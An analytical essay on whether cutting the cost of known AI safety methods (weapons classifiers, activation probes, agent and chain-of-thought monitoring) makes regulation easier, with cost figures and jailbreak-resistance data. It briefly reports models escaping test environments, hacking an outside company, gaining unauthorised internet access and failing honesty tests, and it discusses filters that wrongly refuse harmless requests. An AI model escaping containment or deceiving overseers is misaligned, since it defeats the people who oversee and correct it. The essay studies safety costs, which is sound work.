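# Making known AI safety methods cheaper as a way to ease regulation

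## What is being proposed, and by whom?

One strategy for technical people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) is to make known safety methods cheaper. Proponents hold that if researchers cut the cost of installing and running a safety method, AI companies will resist it less and lawmakers will find it easier to require.

Some filters read a chatbot's answers and block instructions for making weapons. If such a filter adds about 25% to the model's running cost, a company can tell legislators that requiring it would raise the price of every answer the company sells. That argument is hard to make credibly if the filter adds only about 1%. These filters have been getting cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, compares four designs, and the one Anthropic built for live use needed the least computing and was the most resistant to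 attack.

A safety method is any technique that lowers the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Examples include filters, training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, tests that developers run before release, and monitoring afterward. The strategy concerns existing methods. Inventing new ones is a separate line of research, though the two compete for many of the same people.

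### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is researchers' term for the extra cost of a safe AI system compared with an otherwise equal unsafe one. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising it. It also explains why companies resist this cost even when they later wish they had accepted it. Before release, they vividly feel the danger that a faster rival will get there first, and the precautions may turn out to be unnecessary.

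With no tax, a developer has no reason to release an unsafe system. At the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none. markovial and Dakara, two pseudonymous contributors to the Alignment Forum, expect real cases to fall between these extremes.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Performance taxes make the model worse at something, development taxes use up staff time, computing and paid human feedback, and time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one fit for release. A company deciding whether to fight a rule will want a finer breakdown, because computation, lost performance, false refusals, delay, staff time and integration work behave quite differently.

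Lost performance and extra computation are partly interchangeable, since a developer can often use more computation to recover performance. Suppose a model scores Z on a task before safety training and Z′ afterwards. Leike measures the tax as the percentage of extra computation the safer model needs per answer to score Z again. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must generate four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as the 100% figure does, gives 30%. Filters and monitors add computation more directly, on top of what the model uses.

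A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, seems to have encountered one when he asked Anthropic's model Claude a detailed question about N95 and surgical masks. He recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that Claude would not answer, probably because of new safeguards against helping anyone start a pandemic. Standard benchmarks measure this sort of problem poorly, but customers notice it. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. He adds that the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

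Leike drew on his own work for figures on delay and staff time. The safety training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, took about nine months. With code and data to reuse, OpenAI could later do a pretty good job in three. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and he thought most of this expense did not depend on the model's size. This matters for regulation because a fixed development cost shrinks as a share of the budget when models get bigger, and someone outside the company can pay it once for everyone. Running a filter on every answer, by contrast, adds a cost for as long as the filter is in use.

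Integration work is the least visible item. A method that performs well in a paper still has to fit a company's product, its customers' privacy terms and its engineers' habits. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that trying out a safety idea there tends to reveal a hundred ways it breaks, and that the idea often turns out to be a bigger burden than anyone thought. He also said that much of the burden of tighter security is lost productivity.

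The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because GPT-3 had not been trained to help them. Where the tax is positive, Leike suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even 10% could be prohibitive for companies that sell access to their models, since their customers can easily switch supplier. He also thinks companies would have an incentive to avoid the tax without any competition, because a worse model is worth less to its buyers and each day of delay loses sales.

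A method can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts alignment proposals by performance, cost and date, and judges that training AI systems to hold human values would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost but would probably arrive late. Calling a method cheap therefore requires specifying what is being measured. For example, a filter that adds almost no computing overhead but blocks one in ten legitimate biology questions is not cheap for a company that sells to biologists.

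### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano gave the field its standard division of approaches to the alignment tax. The reference entry *alignment tax* dates the talk to 3 April 2020. One approach is to get actors to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or by helping groups coordinate to accept it together. The other is to reduce the tax, by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

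Regulation is a way to get the tax paid. A law that requires a safeguard makes every company bear the cost at once, so no company loses ground to a rival by bearing it. Engineering work on cheaper filters is a way to reduce the tax. The proposal is to reduce the tax so that it becomes easier to make every company pay what remains.

Christiano's division doesn't imply that link, and one can imagine the opposite. If the tax fell to zero, companies would have no reason to skip the safeguard, and a law would add little except for stragglers. If the tax stayed very high, no legislature would require the safeguard. The proposal is most useful between these extremes, where a method is cheap enough that a mandate looks reasonable but expensive enough that some companies would otherwise skip it.

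### What a rule costs the companies it binds

The alignment tax exists whether or not there is any law, whereas compliance cost is what a rule costs those it binds. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) follows OECD guidance in dividing compliance cost into administrative and substantive costs. Administrative cost covers producing and processing paperwork. Substantive cost covers changing the product to meet the standard, and includes the cost of a delayed release.

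Complying with regulation can be expensive. California estimated that initial compliance with its consumer privacy act would cost roughly $55 billion. In nuclear plants, quality-control and quality-assurance requirements account for an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. O'Keefe and Frazier also count opportunity cost, the return a company would have earned by using the same people and money elsewhere. They think this may exceed the other costs over time.

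Cheaper safety methods lower only part of the cost of complying with a rule. If a rule requires filters, a filter that uses less computation lowers the substantive cost, but the developer must still document that the filter works and report when it fails. Software that writes the reports reduces that second cost but not the first. O'Keefe and Frazier are mainly interested in savings of the second kind. They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running evaluations, compiling transparency reports and filing incident disclosures, and they argue that this eases the choice between regulating too early and regulating too late. They say they disagree with each other about how much to regulate AI, but they agree on this point. They also warn that regulation can stay costly even after AI does much of the compliance work.

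### Steinhardt: technology that drives governance

Jacob Steinhardt makes the proposal most directly in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026). He is a machine-learning researcher who leads Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. He asks what people with strong technical skills should do with their careers if they think governance matters. He uses "governance" to mean the constraints, incentives and oversight that shape how companies develop AI.

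Steinhardt criticizes both of the usual approaches. He argues that safety research inside a company does little to change the company's incentives, so it still depends on leaders who face commercial pressure and competition. People who move into policy give up their main advantage and must compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. He recommends building technology that changes what outsiders can see and how much good conduct costs. He claims this currently does more good per person than technical work that ignores governance or policy work without a technical basis.

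He relies on two mechanisms. Measurement makes a problem visible and lets a regulator hold someone responsible for it. Falling costs make good conduct practical and sometimes remove a trade-off. His evidence for both comes from outside AI, mainly from climate policy, food safety and the COVID-19 pandemic.

On AI, Steinhardt writes mostly about measurement. He wants public scores for deception and for sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user). He thinks companies would compete on these scores as carmakers compete on fuel economy. He also wants standard test suites. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to run evaluations with standardised, state-of-the-art tools, and California's SB 53 sets similar expectations for the same class of developers. Steinhardt argues that without reproducible tests, developers largely decide how to measure their own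 systems. The cost argument needs the technology to come before the law, but in this example the law came first and the technology has to catch up.

When Steinhardt discusses cost, he mostly means the cost of oversight. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, often spends person-months on a single suite of evaluations, because people must attempt the tasks for comparison, run many trials and read the results by hand. Transluce's tool Docent speeds up the analysis of results. Steinhardt also wants secure enclaves, protected hardware in which an auditor could test a model without being able to copy it, and cryptographic proofs that would let a company show how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

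All of these make it cheaper to find out whether a system is dangerous, but not to fix one that is. A legislature could use them to require testing, though a developer whose model failed the test would still pay full price for the safeguard. So Steinhardt's essay supports cheaper evaluation as a way to get evaluation rules, and only by extension cheaper safeguards as a way to get safeguard rules. He also hopes that once evaluation is cheap, market forces and liability will do much to make developers act more safely, in which case the main improvement would come without a mandate.

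Steinhardt's case rests on the claim that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack measurement infrastructure, cheap evaluation tools and well-specified policy options. If he is wrong that they want regulation, better tools could go unused. His organisation makes such tools, and his essay encourages readers to join it or one like it.

### Karnofsky: cheap measures for export

Karnofsky works at Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), which he joined in early 2025. He previously co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. When Karnofsky spoke to 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Wiblin estimated the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called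 the worry about bias legitimate, told listeners not to trust him, and said he was speaking for himself, not the company.

He sees three ways a competitive AI company can reduce risk: developing cheap measures that others copy, making responsibility an advantage in recruiting, and telling the world what its models do. The first is what excites him most about working at Anthropic. The company spends heavily at the start, finds out what breaks, fixes it, and ends up with a measure that rivals can adopt without falling behind. One of his examples is Anthropic's filters, which he said took a good deal of effort to get working at all, and more to make practical enough for other companies.

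His other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique spread through the whole industry. Karnofsky concedes that some people think it spread because it made better products, and that it was never much of a safety measure. The objection has some force, because if the safety methods that spread are the ones that also sell, their success is weak evidence that a method would spread if it protected the public but did nothing for the customer.

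Karnofsky's model for changing companies comes from farm animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, though Karnofsky puts adherence at only about 50%, "maybe more". He thinks the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals. He suspects that in AI, less of the work is protest and more is working out what to ask for and making it practical.

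Karnofsky gives government a smaller and later role than Steinhardt does. He sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without rules that bind everyone, but he finds companies far easier to move than legislatures. In 2025 he thought that people concerned about AI were putting slightly too much effort into policy, especially US federal policy. Meanwhile, companies can build prototypes of such rules. He helped develop responsible scaling policies, documents in which a developer says it will put certain protections in place if its models reach some dangerous capability. He wanted these policies to push companies to prepare and to give regulators something tested to work from. By his account, most of the AI safety regulation that has passed or looks likely to pass borrows heavily from the practices and wording of these policies, although he called the regulatory environment as a whole very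 disappointing.

### The argument in five premises

Neither man lays out his reasoning as a proof. Put together, their statements come to something like this:

1. Research can cut the cost of a known safety method a good deal without ruining the protection it gives.
2. Developers adopt a safety method once it is cheap.
3. Lower cost makes a legal duty to use the method easier to enact.
4. The method still works on the models that matter, including ones more capable than those on which researchers developed it.
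5. Extra researchers change the outcome, because the savings would otherwise come later or not at all.

Adoption and legislation are partly separate routes. A legislature could require a cheap method that no company uses yet, though this would probably be easier if some companies already used it. Both routes depend on the other three premises. If each of those three and the premise about legislation has an 80% chance of being true, and the four are independent, the chance that the work leads to a useful law is about 41%.

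Steinhardt and Karnofsky both argue from experience, without giving figures, that research can cut costs. Steinhardt reports that work with many users made Docent cheaper and better, and Karnofsky points to Anthropic's filters.

Karnofsky gives the fullest argument about adoption. He says that companies compete for staff who care about safety, so a cheap measure may need only mild pressure to spread, though he accepts that some companies will do less than others. Steinhardt mostly assumes that demand will rise as prices fall, but admits that there is not yet mass-market demand for the harder evaluations. Leike's account of the alignment tax explains why high cost stops companies from adopting a method. It doesn't follow that low cost is enough to make them adopt it, so his account supports a weaker claim than Karnofsky or Steinhardt needs.

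Steinhardt's central claim is that making safety methods cheaper makes it easier to require them by law, and he defends it by historical analogy. Karnofsky's evidence addresses a slightly different point, since lawmakers who borrow the wording of company policies may do so because it exists and companies have already agreed to it, whatever the measures cost. O'Keefe and Frazier come closest to arguing that lower costs ease regulation in the case of AI itself, though mainly for compliance tasks that AI can automate.

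Steinhardt does not argue that today's methods will work on later models. Karnofsky partly does. He expects many of the same measures to stay affordable and to matter more as models improve, and he hopes that human-level systems will help build better protections before anything stronger arrives, but he says nobody knows yet whether we can make such systems safe. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike wrote that the same techniques will at some point stop working on more capable models, so refining the current training process will not shorten the wait for future ones.

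The remaining question is how much an extra researcher would add. Steinhardt argues that the field is short of people who combine technical skill with a feel for governance, and that evaluation work attracts too few of them because it lacks glamour. Karnofsky says there is plenty of useful work and tells people to go where they will thrive, which is more career advice than an estimate of what one more person adds. He has also observed that when safety staff leave a company, it tends to move other employees into their jobs, so a newcomer may partly displace someone who would have done the work anyway. Commercial interest is another reason for doubt, since a developer that runs a filter on every answer already has a strong reason to make it cheaper.

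## What do known safety methods cost, and how far can research cut that?

Anthropic published the cost of its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 and again in January 2026, and the two figures show this alignment tax falling. The classifiers are models that filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by sorting it into harmful and harmless.

Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a written list of the content users may and may not have. For example, users may have recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many sample requests and answers for each kind of content, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Because Claude writes most of the training data, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating more samples.

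### From 24% to 1%

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early prototype, and none found a single approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, and it used so much computation that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy.

The company's reworked version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

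In 2025 Anthropic described this as "only minimal additional cost". A year later, the company's own paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* said that the overhead and the refusals had limited how practical the system was to deploy. A developer's description of a cost as small is therefore a poor guide to whether it finds the method practical to deploy.

The 2025 design had one classifier for the user's request and a smaller one that read only the answer. The researchers first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then follows the answer as the model writes it. A classifier judges an answer better when it can also read the request, and testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt. But the computing cost rose by 50%, because the larger classifier now had to read the answers too.

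Next, the researchers split the work into a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive check. A smaller, weaker model is good enough for the first check, which can be oversensitive because a false alarm adds only a little computation and the customer still gets an answer. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

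Finally, replacing the first check with an activation probe cut the cost roughly another eightfold. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while writing.

The table shows the researchers' comparison of the four designs. In it, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew harmful detail on more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities and attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
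|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (2025) | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with an activation probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% when the filter runs on traffic to its model Claude Opus 4.0. The table gives a similar figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The researchers claim a 40-fold reduction, but they measure it from the exchange classifier, which has a higher overhead than the 2025 design. Measured from the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still very large for a year's work.

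In the table, refusals of live traffic fell by about a third, from 0.073% under the 2025 design to 0.05% under the final one. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two numbers come from different measurements. The final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests is still low, although the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

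### Why the cascade saves so much

The saving follows from a short formula for the average cost of checking one exchange:

cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In the two-stage cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore about 43% of the second stage's cost (33% for the first stage plus 10% for the second). The first stage made up more than three-quarters of that total, so better tuning could not have saved much more, since the cost would have been 33% even if nothing had been escalated.

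A probe removes that floor because its own cost is close to zero. On live traffic it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, which gives a total cost of 0 + 0.055 × 1, or 0.055. That is about one-eighth of 0.43, in line with the eightfold reduction that the researchers report. The cost is now roughly the share of exchanges that the probe escalates, so it doubles if that share doubles, whether because customers ask about more sensitive subjects or because the developer wants to be more careful.

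The formula explains less of the earlier step. It predicts a 2.3-fold saving (from 1 to 0.43), but the researchers report 5.4-fold. They attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier and the software improvements that came with it. Combined with the formula's 2.3, that would give about a sevenfold saving, which is more than they report, so either the published figures are rough or the formula leaves out some cost. Anthropic would probably have gotten most of the threefold saving without an extra safety researcher, as its small models and software improved, but the cascade and the probe took deliberate safety research.

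The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer. The probe multiplies every number by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results to get a score. The model in the researchers' example has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each. One multiplication and one addition per number comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

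Only someone who runs the model can use this method. A business that buys answers from a developer over the internet never receives the model's internal numbers, so it must pay for a separate classifier if it wants its own filter. Each probe also works with only one model. Anthropic's final design uses a probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another developer could copy the design but would have to train its own probe.

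Anthropic trains the probe on whole exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, but the probe must score an answer while the model is still writing it, and a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. Under the usual training rule, the probe would learn to give harmless openings a middling score. Anthropic made two changes. It averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer, and it gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Probes trained without either change let through the most attacks.

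The probe is cheaper than the separate classifier and also supplies information that the classifier lacks. The two make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

Researchers outside Anthropic had already reached similar conclusions. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as those about medical problems. The probes did about as well as separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and needed about a millionth of the computation. This reduction is larger than Anthropic's partly because their probe reads only one of Llama's 80 layers,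 while the probe in Anthropic's example reads every layer of its model.

When McKenzie and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best full-sized monitor. Such a probe is reasonable as a first stage but poor at making final decisions. Their cascades matched the performance of a monitor used alone, at a half to a third of the cost. Anthropic's final cascade, by the formula, costs about an eighteenth as much as running its second stage on everything. One likely reason for the larger saving is that nearly all of a chatbot's live traffic is harmless, whereas half of McKenzie and colleagues' test examples were high-stakes, and a cascade saves most when the cases it looks for are rare. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it noticeably. This keeps the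 cost of adapting a probe low, though it can still fail on text unlike its training data.

The probe itself can work in stages. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary probe and add terms that multiply the model's internal numbers together, which lets the probe detect combinations of them. It computes the terms one at a time and stops as soon as the score is clear, so only ambiguous requests need the extra computation. On some of the four models they tested, the added terms improved accuracy on certain kinds of harmful request by up to 10% over an ordinary probe. They suggest that developers and regulators could use more of the same probe's terms when they want stronger protection.

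For Anthropic's filter, though, little computation is left to save. If the overhead is already 1%, better engineering can save at most that 1%. Further work would have to address refusals, other kinds of misuse, or the time it takes to test each version.

### How solid the figures are

Of the four designs, the first, from 2025, guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the difference in models barely affects how the first two designs compare on robustness, because the strength of the classifier matters most. But it does affect the cost percentages. Anthropic's figure of 1% is for Opus, a large and expensive model. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model, so a company selling cheap answers would pay proportionally more for the same protection.

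The evidence on protection is limited for the last design in the table, because its rate is based on a single vulnerability. If that design were no better than the 2025 one, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the two-stage cascade, that chance would have been about 50%. Anthropic also changed the testers' rewards and questions after the first two rounds. The results are consistent with an almost 30-fold fall in costs with no visible loss of protection, but they do not establish that the cheapest design is also the strongest.

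Experts outside the reward programme broke the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Several outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked various versions of the system, but the figures for computation and refusals are the developer's own. The refusal figure came from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real conversations without acting on them, so customers could not complain about its refusals.

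All of this concerns one kind of misuse, which is probably easy for a cascade to handle because few customers ask about nerve agents. Many customers ask for help with computer security, and a network defender's request can look very much like an attacker's. A filter for computer security would have to escalate more traffic and would refuse more paying customers.

### What other methods cost

OpenAI runs a monitor with much the same structure but about twenty times the compute overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that check every token the company's models produce in monitored work, and automated investigators that follow up on anything suspicious. Together they use compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation spent running the models) that they monitor, though the figure varies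 considerably by type of work.

The second stage probably accounts for much of the difference. A weapons filter reads a question and an answer, while OpenAI's investigators go through an agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. As a hypothetical example, if an investigation took twice as much computation as the work under investigation, and 10% of the work needed one, the overhead would be about 20% even if the first stage used almost no computation. OpenAI's 20% overhead is close to Anthropic's in 2025. It may fall in the same way, although nobody has yet shown that a short check can replace reading a long history.

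Lower unit costs also need not reduce the total, because a developer whose monitor becomes half as expensive may monitor twice as much. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated this monitoring on its highest-risk work. That month, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

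Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning to detect unwanted plans or conduct. A developer that uses it has to pay for the monitor and may also have to run a different model from the one it would otherwise choose. For OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining computation of the smallest. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that scored about equally on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could score as well as a large one that reasoned briefly. A monitor could predict the small model's behaviour more reliably, but the small model used more computation.

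OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. A developer can either use extra computation or hold computation fixed and accept a slightly less capable model. Leike measured the alignment tax using the same trade-off. OpenAI's researchers trained each model only once, and they did not count the extra time a customer would wait when a model reasons for longer. They also found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done made its behaviour easier to monitor. This costs less, since a developer needs to ask those questions only when something looks wrong. All of this assumes that models will keep writing reasoning that a monitor can use. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this may be fragile.

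Developers pay for safety training and for filtering training data once per model. Leike's guess of 5–20% for InstructGPT is several years old and unlikely to hold for current models. The cost is also harder to isolate now. OpenAI now trains its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and to stop exploiting loopholes in their tasks. A model that cheats is also a worse product, so OpenAI would spend part of that money even if it had no concern for safety.

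A rough calculation suggests that computation is no obstacle to data filtering. Suppose a classifier with 4 billion parameters reads every token of the training data once, using about 8 billion operations per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 600 billion operations per token. The filter would then add about 1.3% to the training computation. If a keyword search ran first and passed only a tenth of the documents to the classifier, that would fall to about 0.13%. The main drawback would be losing useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and a developer can only detect that loss by testing the finished model.

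Pre-release evaluation takes people's time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's filter, which is about 43 working weeks for one person. In a week-long public trial of the 2025 version, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four who cleared every level. This much time and money is small for a frontier developer, but it recurs with each new version and would be noticeable for a university group or a small company. Better tools can reduce the hours needed.

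Security is the hardest item to price. OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had to isolate the programs that its models write, cut risky work off from the internet, and rebuild services that many projects had shared. The closest public figure is for the investigation of the July attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts told *Fortune* the computation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

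| Method | When the developer pays | Size of the cost | What research could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter (Anthropic) | With every answer | About 1% more computation; 0.05% of live traffic refused | Refusals; little computation is left to save |
| Monitoring of agents (OpenAI) | With every monitored task | Roughly 20% of the computation monitored | Cost of each investigation; number of escalations |
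| Chain-of-thought monitoring | With every answer, and in the choice of model | The monitor's computation, plus a monitorability tax | Length of reasoning needed; cost of the monitor |
| Safety training | Once per model | 5–20% of the original model's development cost (an old guess for InstructGPT) | Staff time, by reusing code and data |
| Filtering of training data | Once per model | About 1% of training computation in the example above | Computation; loss of useful knowledge |
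| Pre-release evaluation | With each new version | About 1,700 hours of testing for one filter | Testers' time |
| Security | Continuously, and after incidents | $4–15 million in computation to investigate one attack (outside estimate) | Engineering time, through shared tools |

The rows use different units, so adding them up would not give a total alignment tax. But they suggest that research could save the most on agent monitoring, at 20%, and on security work that delays a whole laboratory.

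### Costs that engineering cannot remove

Some of the largest safety costs of 2026 came from pauses in training. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October. The two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, for the training they covered.

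OpenAI also withheld a finished model, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November. Customers therefore waited two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

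The next delays could be longer. Exame, citing interviews by the news site Axios, also reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think some unreleased models may never reach the public, because they were harder to control in internal tests. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

Anthropic has also accepted delays. It temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had forced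 the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Engineering can shorten some of this waiting. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and some agents reached the live internet. The company fixed what they found before it resumed training. The pause might have been shorter if OpenAI had done this work in the spring, and well-tested containment software that every developer could install would spare others the same pause. Better tools could also reduce the time spent writing safety documentation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement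 learning run.

The loss a developer can expect from a failed test is the chance of failure, times the length of the delay that follows, times the cost of each week of delay. Running the test more cheaply changes none of the three. A more sensitive test may even raise the expected loss, because it catches failures that a weaker one would miss. If OpenAI's honesty tests had cost nothing to run, GPT-6.1 Astra would still have failed them. Training models to behave better does lower the expected loss, because fewer of them fail, but that is a different research programme from making known methods cheaper.

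Lowering the cost of safety methods won't remove every objection to regulation. A company that opposes a law because it could stop a release will still have that reason to object, however cheap filters become. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its own requirements slow its releases.

Part of what a developer loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do in the meantime, and a common rule can reduce that part of the loss, which engineering cannot do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have acknowledged that the September pause hurt the company's competitive position. They propose shared standards under which developers that put safety first would not fall behind for doing so, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Every developer would still lose the revenue from the weeks it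 waited.

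## Do developers adopt a safety method once it is cheap?

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of a model's usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. If so, people who want more safety can improve the methods, for example by making filters cheaper, so that each bit of lost usefulness gives more protection. They can also enlarge the budget, for example by persuading a company to delay a risky release.

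The post's author often uses this model but thinks it describes only some developers. Whether a lower price leads to more safety depends on why the developer spends anything on safety.

### Why the developer's motive matters

Suppose a developer shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but is hurrying to stay ahead of a rival that is a year behind, because it thinks the rival catching up would be disastrous. It weighs the danger from its own AI against the danger of falling behind, and uses any safety method whose protection is worth the delay. If a method causes less delay, the developer is more likely to use it. Making the developer more capable also leads it to spend more on safety, because extra speed is worth less to a company that is already fast. The author expects this effect to be weak in practice, since advances soon leak to other companies.

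Other developers care much less about the risk but employ people who care a lot and could quit. In the simplest bargain, the company agrees to give up a fixed amount of resources for safety measures and lets these employees choose the measures. For example, if the company will give up 10% of its computing, a filter that adds 24% is over the limit. If the filter adds only 1%, the employees can choose it and still have 9% for other measures. They can also see whether the company keeps its side of the bargain, because they work there.

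Reducing the burden of a safety method does less to improve safety when a developer answers to regulators, outside risk assessors or the public, whose beliefs differ from the safety researcher's. The company then looks for the least burdensome way to satisfy them. It may leave out the filter if none of them asks for it, even though the burden is only 1%, and it may adopt a far more burdensome measure that protects nobody if they ask for that. Redwood Research suggests that the loss of usefulness may explain less than half of whether outsiders can get a company to adopt a measure, with the rest depending on factors such as how easily they can understand and check it.

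In theory, a legal cap on the total risk a company may impose would make the company want the cheapest protection that really works. The author thinks such a cap is unlikely to work. The author expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed those figures would take much more drastic action than arguing about the threshold. If a company passed its risk assessment under such a law, the author thinks the assessment would almost certainly be inaccurate.

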